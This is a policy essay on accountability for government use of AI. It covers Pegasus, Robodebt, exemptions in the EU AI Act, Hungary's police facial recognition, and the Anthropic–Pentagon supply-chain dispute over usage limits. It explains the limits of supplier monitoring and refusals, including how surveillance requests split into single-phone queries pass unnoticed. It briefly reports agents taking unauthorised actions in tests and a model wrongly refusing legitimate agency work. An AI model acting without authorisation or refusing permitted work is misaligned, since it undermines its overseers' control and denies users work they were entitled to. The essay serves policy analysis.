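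The American measures have made it more expensive to sell spyware. This year a Greek court convicted executives of another spyware company, the first such criminal conviction according to Meta's *Fighting Spyware* (2026). But these penalties fall on the suppliers, while the governments that chose the targets have mostly gone unpunished. El Faro's journalists sued NSO because suing a foreign state is difficult, but the suit did not recover their data or reveal who had targeted them.

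### How far the comparison with frontier AI holds

The plainest lesson from Robodebt is that a government should have to prove its claims against people. A government that uses a model to flag people for fraud can repeat Robodebt's mistake if it treats the model's output as true until the person disproves it. The mistake doesn't depend on how the software works, so the lesson applies to a frontier model as much as to a formula.

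Australia's eventual remedy for Robodebt would be harder to repeat with a language model. The royal commission called Robodebt's automation "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, because the rules stayed the same until a person changed them. This was terrible for recipients, but it helped the courts because every debt based only on income averaging had the same fault. One test case could discredit all of them, and officials could search their files for the rest. A language model may misread one payslip and read the next correctly, so finding one error doesn't identify the others.

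The royal commission also wanted agencies to release their algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. That works for income averaging, which is simple enough to explain in a sentence. But Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* warns that people may never be able to reconstruct how an AI system reached a decision. Agencies can partly make up for this by keeping every input and output and having officials write their own reasons for each decision, but only if they do so from the start.

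Vetting customers is also harder for frontier AI than for Pegasus, because frontier AI is general-purpose. Pegasus breaks into phones, which is dangerous enough that its seller can reasonably ask whether a particular police force should have it at all. That question makes little sense for a chatbot the force wants for drafting letters, but it might matter if the force later used the chatbot to read journalists' messages. An assessment before access can't foresee every such change, so it would need to cover particular uses, and someone would have to repeat it when those uses changed.

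An AI company can withdraw a model that it hosts, whereas the NSA could not recall EternalBlue once the Shadow Brokers had published it. Even a stolen frontier model would need a lot of expensive hardware to run at scale. But the company loses the ability to withdraw a model when it runs on a classified network or has open weights. What a model produces can also be as easy to steal as EternalBlue was. If an agency asks a model to find flaws in Windows, the resulting list could fit in an email, and the company could not get it back by withdrawing the model.

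The Pegasus case is a warning against relying too much on the supplier, even one that can monitor its customers. NSO could cut off abusive customers and sometimes did, but others kept spying on journalists. An AI company may be more scrupulous, and it has many more customers, so it depends less on any one of them. Still, it would be judging a government that pays it and may also regulate it. WhatsApp had no such conflict when it detected a Pegasus attack in 2019, because it wasn't selling anything to the spies. It could detect the attack because it ran the service they were abusing, which suggests that outside companies and researchers can be a useful check on a supplier.

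AI agents can also act without authorisation, a form of lost control that is mostly absent from these cases. WannaCry spread without further instructions, but it repeated the same steps on each machine, and a researcher halted most of it within hours by registering a web address that the program contacted before it ran. An agent can try another route when one fails. Agents took unauthorised actions in the British institute's tests without anyone having stolen them. Secure storage and staff vetting might have kept EternalBlue from leaking, but they would not stop an agent that an authorised official had started for a legitimate purpose. The agency would also have to limit which systems the agent could reach and have someone monitor it with the power to switch it off.

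## How do exemptions for the state weaken AI regulation?

The Australian and Dutch agencies broke laws that applied to them, so courts and inquiries could eventually hold them to those laws. But many AI laws don't cover certain government uses. A *state exemption* is a provision that frees government bodies from AI rules that bind others. Some exemptions remove the rule itself, while others keep it but remove the public record or the fine that would help enforce it.

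### What the laws leave out

The widest exemption in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is Article 2(3), which excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army or its contractor runs them. The Act applies again if the police borrow an army's system to investigate ordinary crime, because the system is then no longer used exclusively for those purposes. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public also keeps its duties as a developer when a spy agency becomes a customer. The agency's own use is exempt, so the Act doesn't require the agency to assess the risks or report a serious incident.

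Police forces get narrower exceptions. Article 5 bans them from using *real-time remote biometric identification* in public places. This software identifies people in a crowd by their faces while they are still there. Police may use it only to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours.

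A new Italian decree uses this option, according to Biometric Update's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*. The decree limits live identification to specific threats and missing persons, and it requires the police to build a separate database for each event and delete it afterwards.

Other bans in Article 5 also leave out much police work. Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions, but the ban doesn't cover police interrogations. Using AI to predict who will commit a crime is unlawful only if the prediction rests solely on profiling, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban on live identification covers the use of these systems but not their sale, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, so a company can lawfully sell a police force a system that the force is rarely allowed to use.

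The EU AI Act's registration rules affect enforcement. The Act sets up a public database of high-risk systems, but Article 49(4) puts those used for policing, migration and border control in a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. A journalist will be able to look up software that ranks job applicants, for example, but not software that ranks asylum seekers. Entries in the closed section also omit the description of what data a system uses and how it works.

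Article 99(8) of the EU AI Act lets each member state decide whether and how much to fine its own public bodies. A company that breaks an Article 5 ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A police force that does the same may face no fine, although a regulator could still order it to stop.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Unlike most AI law, the convention is aimed mainly at governments and leaves them more freedom in how they deal with private companies. But Article 3 excludes national defence entirely and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, provided that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

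American state laws on frontier AI bind the companies that develop it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the two main ones. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours, but neither sets up an independent way to verify the reports. Neither law imposes duties on a police department that buys a model. California's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a developer's published safety plan need not cover that activity. The budget office's rules apply to federal agencies but exclude national security systems.

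### Hungary's cameras

Hungary tested these limits within weeks of the Article 5 bans taking effect. In March 2025 its parliament let the police ban any assembly that broke a 2021 law against showing homosexuality or gender change to children. Attending a banned march became a petty offence with a fine of up to about €500, and organisers risked a year in prison. The same package allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify suspects in any petty offence, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group. Hungary had first authorised the technology in 2016 for use against terrorists and international criminals, according to Qubit's *A Tisza-kormány feladata lenne az arcfelismerő rendszerekről szóló törvény eltörlése* (2026).

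Lawyers at four rights groups worked out from the legislation how the matching works (Simon, Iwańska and colleagues (2025), *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*). The police film an assembly, take a still image of a face and send it to a system at the national forensic institute. The system turns the face into a numerical template and compares it with templates made from identity cards, passports and driving licences. It returns codes for the five closest matches, and an officer decides which of them might be the suspect.

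Whether Hungary's use of facial recognition breaks EU law depends largely on how quickly police can identify people, as a European Commission spokesperson said, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. The Commission's guidelines treat identification as real-time unless the delay is long enough for the person to have probably left. Simon and colleagues argue that the police's direct connection to the institute lets them identify a marcher within moments, and that none of the ban's exceptions covers a peaceful march. They add that Hungary can't avoid the ban by calling attendance an "infraction", because EU courts consider an offence's nature and penalty as well as its label.

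They are surely right about the exceptions. The timing is harder to settle, because they inferred it from the statute and were still waiting for the police to answer a freedom-of-information request. If officers matched the photographs a week later, the use would be high-risk under the Act rather than banned, and the high-risk rules for police systems don't apply until December 2027.

Several bodies could have intervened, but none of them stopped the police from having the power.

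| Who could act | What they could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria** | Overturn the ban on a particular march | It overturned three bans and upheld others |
| **A Hungarian AI regulator** | Order the police to stop, and fine them if Hungary allowed it | The EU's deadline for naming one fell five weeks after the Budapest march |
| **The European Commission** | Take Hungary to the EU's highest court | It won a case over the 2021 law, but none over the cameras appears to have followed |
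| **The Commission's AI Office** | Ask Hungary how the system worked | Rights groups asked it to do so, with no published result |

The Kúria's rulings show how little a court can do one case at a time. ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026) records that on 27 June 2025 the court overturned a police ban on a march planned for the next day, because the police had shown only a "plausible link" to an earlier banned event. The police banned the march again the next morning.

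ILGA-Europe, an LGBTI rights organisation, estimates that 300,000 people joined Budapest Pride anyway, while Modern Ghana's *LGBTQ rights in Hungary* puts the figure at up to 200,000. The police brought no proceedings against participants, but prosecutors charged Budapest's mayor and the organiser of a later march in Pécs. In March 2026 the courts suspended both cases and referred the law to the Constitutional Court.

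Máté Szabó of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union told a public meeting that the cameras had already warned people that anyone who joined the crowd might later be identified. The deterrent effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the people who stayed at home, and the size of the crowd suggests that many people came anyway.

Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán's government in April 2026. That month, the EU's highest court ruled that the 2021 law violated EU law. The police allowed the 2026 Pride marches. On 13 October, parliament voted 139 to 51 to repeal the law's anti-LGBT provisions, according to Boursorama's *En Hongrie, la majorité pro-UE commence à supprimer les lois anti-LGBT+ d'Orban*. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that Human Rights Watch has pointed out that similar wording remains in the constitution and the assembly law.

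In September the new government had still not changed the facial recognition law, according to Qubit, and no repeal appears to have followed by early December. The marches are legal again, but the law remains, so the police can still use the system for any petty offence. Szabó thinks parliament could repeal the law as quickly as it passed it. He also warned that people find it easy to judge a surveillance power by how they expect the present government to use it, and this government is popular.

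Orbán's government justified the law as child protection, without relying on the national security exemption. It didn't need the exemption because nobody was in a position to enforce the ban that did apply. Hungary is therefore better evidence of weak enforcement against the state than of harm from Article 2(3). Karolina Iwańska, one of the lawyers who analysed the law, expects governments that want to avoid accountability to cite national security in future. Only national bodies could then check them, and those bodies vary widely between countries.

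### From an exempt agency to weaker rules for everyone

An exemption for the state can harm the people it exposes without weakening the regulation of companies. It might also weaken that regulation in five ways, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

One way exemptions weaken AI regulation is through the government's role as a customer. A security ministry may come to rely on a company's model, and a regulator in the same government may then find a fault that would justify a fine or a recall. The ministry doesn't want to lose the model, so it presses the regulator to be lenient. If the regulator gives in, the company's other customers lose protection too. An exempt ministry has little stake in the rule, and it can keep both its contract and its lobbying secret.

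The history of the AI Act gives this some support. The Commission's first draft excluded only AI for exclusively military purposes, according to *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a paper by ECNL, a civil society law centre. National governments, whose own agencies would be the users, added an exclusion for national security during the negotiations. They were customers exempting themselves, which is not quite the same as protecting a supplier. The Commerce Department's export controls point the other way, since in June 2026 they cut off parts of the NSA along with everyone else. A ministry that depends on a model may also want a strict regulator to find the model's faults.

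Unequal rules might also reduce the goodwill that regulation relies on. A developer that has to document every risk but sees the police document nothing may decide that the rules aren't really about safety, and comply grudgingly or lobby for its own exemption. The regulator would then need more inspectors to get the same result. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that their belief in the legitimacy of the authorities was a better predictor of whether they obeyed the law than their fear of punishment.

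This argument looks like the weakest of the five. Tyler asked individuals about everyday laws, and a company with lawyers and shareholders probably cares more about fines and access to the market. The Hungarian marchers are poor evidence too, because they were defying the ban on Pride rather than protesting about unequal AI rules. The law also doesn't always favour the state. The ban on live facial recognition applies to the police but not to a shopping centre, which is covered by data protection law instead.

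The argument that exemptions hide evidence of failures is much stronger. When a model fails inside an exempt agency, nobody has to report it, so the developer may not fix the fault and the regulator doesn't learn that the rule missed it. The next version of the rule then reflects only the failures that happened in public. Kwon and Casper describe the same problem in companies that use their own models internally. These models don't get the user complaints and researcher tests that public products do, and regulators can't tell where to look without information they could get only by looking. Exempt agencies avoid scrutiny in the same way, and can often prosecute people who leak.

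In Hungary, secrecy kept four specialist organisations from finding out how fast the police could match a face, although the legal question depended on it. Inspectors with clearance can still pass on general lessons without naming an operation, and the NSA put its name to the published advice on AI agents in October. Such advice is useful, but readers can't tell which failures prompted it or what the agencies left out.

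Exemptions can also turn regulatory powers into bargaining tools. Suppose an agency wants to use a model in a way that the supplier forbids. If AI law also forbade that use, the supplier could cite the law in refusing. Because the agency is exempt, the supplier's own terms may be the only obstacle, and the government can press the supplier through export controls, purchasing bans and the choice of trusted partners. If one company gives in, the rest learn that good relations with officials matter more than good safeguards, and they come to see even genuine safety orders as punishment.

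The closest example of a government using its powers to bargain with an AI company is the Pentagon's decision to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over limits on military use, but this is only one case. Governments can also pressure companies without any exemption, as they have with banks and telephone companies. Such bargaining is harder when a separate body holds the regulatory powers and must give reasons that a court can review. The EU's AI Office has more of this separation than an American department, because it is part of the European Commission, which has no army or police force that wants to use a model.

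Finally, exemptions weaken regulation by changing how other countries act. If a government promises not to use AI in some dangerous way but exempts its security agencies, which work in secret, a rival can't check whether it keeps the promise. The rival assumes it won't and doesn't rule out the same use, which the first government then cites as a reason not to rule it out either.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme. Ken Alibek, a former leader of the programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were doing the same. Software is easier to hide than a fermentation plant, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI doesn't even cover defence.

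The best objection comes from the same history. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 without any promise from the Soviet Union, largely because it thought they had little military value, so a state may hold back for its own reasons. Abolishing an exemption would also do little to reassure a rival, since Russia learns nothing when a French judge reviews a French intelligence system in secret. Mutual suspicion probably comes more from how easily states can hide software than from the wording of any AI law.

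EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary*, an open letter from a network of digital rights groups, makes the milder and easier-to-test claim that inaction over Hungary could embolden other EU members. Italy's decree isn't an example of this, because as described it stays within the Act's exceptions.

### When can other law do the job?

The defence of these exemptions begins with the EU's treaties, which make national security the sole responsibility of each member state and so limited the rules EU legislators could write for intelligence agencies. *Recital 24*, the part of the AI Act's preamble that explains Article 2(3), cites this responsibility and describes international law as the better framework for regulating military force.

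The EU's AI Act may exempt more than the EU treaties require. According to Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, the EU's highest court has held that EU law applies when a government pursues national security by imposing obligations on private companies. She argues that the Act's exemption contradicts those rulings because it applies regardless of who does the work. On her account, a government that ordered a developer to hand over its users' data would probably be subject to review by EU courts. An agency that bought a model might not be, since the seller would have agreed to the contract voluntarily. Governments have so far got most of their access to frontier models through contracts.

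The usual practical arguments for these exemptions are secrecy and speed. If a public register disclosed that an agency could recognise voices on a particular network, its targets would stop using that network. Officials looking for a hostage can't wait a week for a committee's approval. Both justify a different procedure, but not a complete exemption. The AI Act already provides a closed register for the police and lets them start an urgent search before a judge has approved it, and a government could set similar rules for an intelligence service under national law.

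Exemptions can also be narrow. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, but it lets authorities with the necessary legal powers create such material to investigate crime, and lets testers check whether a system complies. An outsider with access to the file can check whether there was an investigation. A claim of national security is much harder to check, because the agency usually decides what the term covers.

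The best argument for exemptions is that agencies exempt from AI law are still bound by surveillance statutes and overseen by judges and parliamentary committees, who understand intelligence work better than a product-safety regulator does. In Britain, a judge as well as a minister must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants, inspectors examine the agencies' files, and a tribunal hears complaints from people who can't prove that anyone spied on them. In 2023 that tribunal ruled that MI5, the domestic security service, had for years unlawfully kept data in a system without adequate safeguards. This oversight worked, but slowly, as the inspectors learned of the problem only when MI5 told them in 2019, long after people inside the service had known about it.

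In Hungary, the other law was itself inadequate. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016) that the country's rules on secret surveillance violated the right to privacy, partly because a minister could authorise it without a judge. After journalists reported in 2021 that someone had used Pegasus against Hungarian phones, the country's data protection authority investigated and found nothing unlawful in the cases it examined. Surveillance can be lawful under such rules with only a minister's approval.

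Data protection law doesn't reliably fill the gap either. Vogiatzoglou notes that the EU's two main data protection laws also have national security exclusions, though the same court rulings limit them. Human rights law has no such exclusion, but it works slowly. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), which Simon and colleagues cite, the European Court of Human Rights found that Moscow's police had violated a peaceful protester's privacy by using facial recognition to find and arrest him. He had protested in 2019, and Russia had left the Council of Europe by the time he won.

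Other law is an adequate substitute only if its overseers can learn about a use of AI without waiting for a leak or a confession, inspect the software as well as the warrant, and stop the use. Frontier AI strains oversight that used to work, because surveillance law mostly controls what an agency may collect. A judge who approved the bulk collection of messages ten years ago could assume that analysts would read only a small part of them. A model can now process all of them, and in many legal systems the agency can use one without new approval from the judge.

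## Can an AI company limit what a government does with its models?

Where no AI law binds an agency and surveillance law limits only what data the agency collects, the supplier's usage policy may be the only written rule left on what the agency does with a model. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department fought in court over two such rules. The fullest public account of how the dispute began is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

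### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and the Pentagon got its own version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. Its usage policy was looser than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive hacking. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human involvement. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

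That autumn the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

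Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to buy from and the second that the government needed its product.

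Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unconnected to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" on the contract they were still negotiating.

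### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon relied on two supply-chain laws. Lawfare explained that Anthropic had to sue twice because claims under one of them go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk the law describes** | Sabotage or subversion of a national security system by an "adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation of a product by "any person" |
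| **Court** | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| **Final ruling** | Designation unlawful (27 August) | Designation lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| **Main reason** | The government punished Anthropic for its speech and had no evidence that it was a saboteur | Claude's built-in restrictions were a risk, whatever Anthropic's motives |
| **Effect** | Ended this designation and the wider ban on contractors | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep it out of contractors' defence work |

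On 26 March, Lin provisionally blocked the section 3252 designation, the contractor ban and Trump's order. She delayed her ruling's effect by a week so that the government could appeal, according to Kapoor's *US court suspends Pentagon sanctions against Anthropic* (2026). On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of having a court manage the military's AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They hadn't yet decided who was right, but their refusal let the Pentagon keep removing Claude, while civilian agencies could start using it again.

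The Commerce Department then used a different power against Anthropic, imposing export controls three days after the company released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls kept both models offline from 12 to 30 June. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service analysis by Harris and Cho, lists them beside the Pentagon's actions without claiming that one caused the other. The controls concerned who could use the models, whereas the Pentagon dispute was about what the models could be used for. But the controls showed that the government could take a model away from Anthropic's customers far more easily than Anthropic could take one away from the Pentagon.

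By August the government had largely abandoned its original argument under section 3252, that Anthropic might have a hidden way into models running on military networks. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it had lost trust in Anthropic, citing the company's hostile tone in the press. Lin held that the government had retaliated against protected speech, had denied Anthropic a chance to respond before acting, and had broken the supply-chain law. Her judgment doesn't require the Pentagon to accept a usage policy or to buy from Anthropic.

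Lin also thought the government couldn't really fear sabotage while it was discussing sensitive work on Mythos with Anthropic. This argument is weaker than she suggested, because an agency might want Mythos for finding software flaws and still not want to rely on Claude in battle. Her better evidence was that the four-page memo never explained how Anthropic could disable a model in use.

The D.C. Circuit took a different approach to section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, and it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the San Francisco case. It relied instead on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once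 stopped the model from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic might design a later model to refuse work that the Pentagon believed the contract allowed.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The phrase "any person" gives the majority's reading some support, but under the ruling a company can become a supply-chain risk partly because of restrictions it has openly disclosed. That result is odd because a buyer who knows in advance what a model will refuse can buy another one, an option that a victim of sabotage doesn't have.

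Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The request was still pending in mid-November, and the court appears not to have ruled on it by early December. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* said the government would likely appeal Lin's judgment too. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from work that contractors do for it. Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it for their other customers.

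### What a supplier can enforce

Anthropic defended itself against the charge of sabotage by showing that it had little control. Its evidence came from its own staff, but the government didn't rebut it. The same evidence shows that little could have stopped the Pentagon from ignoring the two prohibitions.

Suppose an agency buys the location records of a million phones and asks a model to work out where each owner lives, works and worships. This would break a ban on mass surveillance. The supplier might try to prevent it through the contract, the model's refusals or monitoring, or by withdrawing service.

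If a supplier finds out that an agency has broken a contract term, it can sue or end the contract. Lin called the usage policy on Claude Gov "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't enforce the policy by technical means or see how the Pentagon was using the model.

A model trained to refuse certain requests will do so wherever it runs. Refusals work best when the request itself is clearly dangerous, such as one for a bomb recipe. But an agency could give the model one phone's movements at a time and ask for a summary. Nothing in each request would show whether this was the only phone or the 900,000th, or whether a judge had signed a warrant. Models can also refuse requests they should answer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

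Monitoring is better at catching patterns. On Anthropic's commercial service, software checks for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. A supplier that also keeps records can later notice a million nearly identical requests. Under *zero data retention*, the supplier agrees not to store a customer's prompts or the model's answers. It can still screen each request as it arrives, but its staff can't later review a month of requests for patterns. An agency has a legitimate reason to want this, since an archive of its prompts would be valuable to foreign spies. Anthropic had even less oversight of Claude Gov, where a monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything.

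Once a copy of Claude is running on a Pentagon system, Anthropic can only decline to supply the next version. It can't withdraw the running copy because it has no way to "access, alter, or shut down" it. It also can't slip in a change through an update, because it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

| | Hosted service | Hosted, with zero data retention | Classified network |
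|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract terms** | The supplier can look for breaches in its own records | The supplier has to catch a breach as it happens | The supplier relies on the agency, leaks or the press |
| **Refusals** | Work on obvious cases, with some mistakes | The same | The same |
| **Monitoring** | Live checks and later review | Live checks only | Little or none by the supplier |
| **Withdrawal** | Immediate | Immediate | Future versions only |

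A company's refusal to supply future versions of a model takes time to affect a government, but it can still hurt. In the May hearing, Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. He meant that the Pentagon would soon need a new model and couldn't be sure what Anthropic would train it to refuse.

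Anthropic's only way to check the Pentagon's compliance with its usage limits on a classified network was to ask. After reports that the military had used Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic reportedly asked the Pentagon how it had used the models, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Pentagon treated such a question as evidence of hostility. Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations, and he later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had put the question to a software vendor. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

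### Who should draw the line?

A commander can't plan an operation that relies on equipment whose maker may object partway through. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had proposed, in December 2025, that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its prohibitions. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer facing incoming missiles would have to reach the right person at the company in time. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any wider role in operations. Even so, the D.C. Circuit majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

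The democratic argument is better still. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off his funding, but neither can remove Amodei. A company that refuses to help with surveillance could later refuse to help defend an ally that its investors dislike. If the makers of satellites, chips and software all attached similar conditions, company boards would be setting part of the country's defence policy. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that governments should set the rules for AI rather than "private companies acting alone". That paper is about safety regulation, not war, and OpenAI had already signed its own deal with the Pentagon by then.

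These are good reasons for the Pentagon not to depend on Anthropic, but they don't justify punishing it. Hegseth had said there were many other vendors, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon off Claude. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the D.C. Circuit that a department that distrusts a model can decline to buy it, and that Congress requires agencies to consider milder measures like this first. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly and faced a "very real prospect of new red lines", Axios reports. Neither point explains why Hegseth also tried to stop a defence contractor from using Claude for unrelated business.

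The first argument for Anthropic's position is that the word "lawful" may rule out very little. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that its analysts had searched commercially bought phone-location data from inside the United States, and that it didn't think it needed a warrant. If an analyst took ten minutes over each phone, checking a million phones would take 83 people a year. The amount of work involved protected most people from such searches, even though the law, on the agency's reading, didn't. A model removes much of that work, and an "all lawful uses" clause gives its supplier no grounds to object.

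The executive also interprets the law for itself, sometimes in secret. From 2006 the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a statute that let it obtain material "relevant" to an investigation. A court that sits in secret accepted that bulk collection met this standard. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised it. A supplier that had agreed to all lawful uses in those years would have had to rely on the government's own assurance that sorting the records was lawful.

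When the Pentagon buys AI for autonomous weapons, it also sets much of the limit on their use. Apart from the laws of war, the main American restriction is a Pentagon directive requiring appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

Anthropic is still not a good lawmaker. Its prohibition on mass surveillance covers only Americans, so it doesn't protect Nigerian or French citizens. The company chose its limits without a vote and could trade them away in its next negotiation. But its power to decline a sale is modest, because the government can still do whatever the law allows with another developer's model or one it builds itself.

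A company's refusal comes close to a veto, however, when no other company's model will do. According to Kapoor, Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use before the dispute. Whatever Hegseth said about other vendors, the Pentagon had reason in February to worry about depending on Anthropic. It responded by finding more suppliers within weeks.

### What rivals do to a red line

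OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". The remark is weak evidence of what those safeguards do, because he was writing about a competitor on the day it won the Pentagon's business from Anthropic.

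With so many rival suppliers available, the Pentagon can avoid one company's prohibition by switching to the next best model. The only drawbacks are the trouble of switching and any loss in quality. For a simple job such as summarising phone records, that loss may be negligible. It is larger when a company has a clear lead. Anthropic's reported NSA contract, which would bar the processing of Americans' data, may be an example. If the final contract includes that term, Anthropic will have won it by having a model the NSA badly wanted. But a lead in frontier AI may last only months, and a company that loses its lead also loses this bargaining power.

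Few suppliers could afford to refuse the Pentagon's clause as Anthropic did. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of the $14 billion in annualised revenue it claimed in February. The dispute also won it customers, as Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order. But Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, as defence contractors and other clients stopped doing business with it. Trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment. A small company that depends on defence contracts would probably accept the clause rather than spend a year litigating in two courts, especially now that the D.C. Circuit has upheld one of the designations.

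Contracts can still help where public oversight is weak. A written prohibition gives an inspector, or an official considering whether to report a superior, a definite standard to compare with the agency's conduct. A contract could also require the agency to keep complete logs and open them to a cleared inspector who doesn't work for the agency or the supplier. This would suit a classified network much better than asking the supplier to police it, and it would answer the Pentagon's complaint about vetoes, because an inspector who reads logs afterwards can't stop an operation. Negotiations can also reveal an agency's position. Members of Congress now know that the Pentagon wanted no contractual limits beyond the law itself on two uses of AI.

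But a contract binds only the parties that sign it, so it doesn't bind the agency's other suppliers. The people whose phones are in the database aren't parties either, so they generally couldn't enforce the prohibition even if they learned about the search. Anthropic could at least sue its government in independent courts, and it won in one of them. A supplier in a country without such courts would have to give in or leave the market. Congress could write the same two limits into a statute, which would bind the agency whichever model it used.

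## Which checks on state power could AI remove, and what could replace them?

A law restrains a government agency only if someone acts when officials break it. Courts and auditors can do this from outside, but they usually act late. Inside the government, officials who receive an unlawful order can refuse it, delay it or report it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 paper from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that governments could lose this internal check as AI takes over officials' work.

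### The people who carry out orders

The paper is mainly about work that only the state may do, such as fighting wars, spying and punishing crime. Outside oversight of this work is already weak, because much of it is secret, suppliers often can't see how agencies use their models, and legislators lack access and expertise. The remaining check is the reluctance of the people who do the work. A president who wants to jail his opponents needs clerks to find them, lawyers to draft charges, police to make arrests and guards to hold them, and any of these people can refuse or delay. If AI does most of their work, he needs only the few people who instruct the systems.

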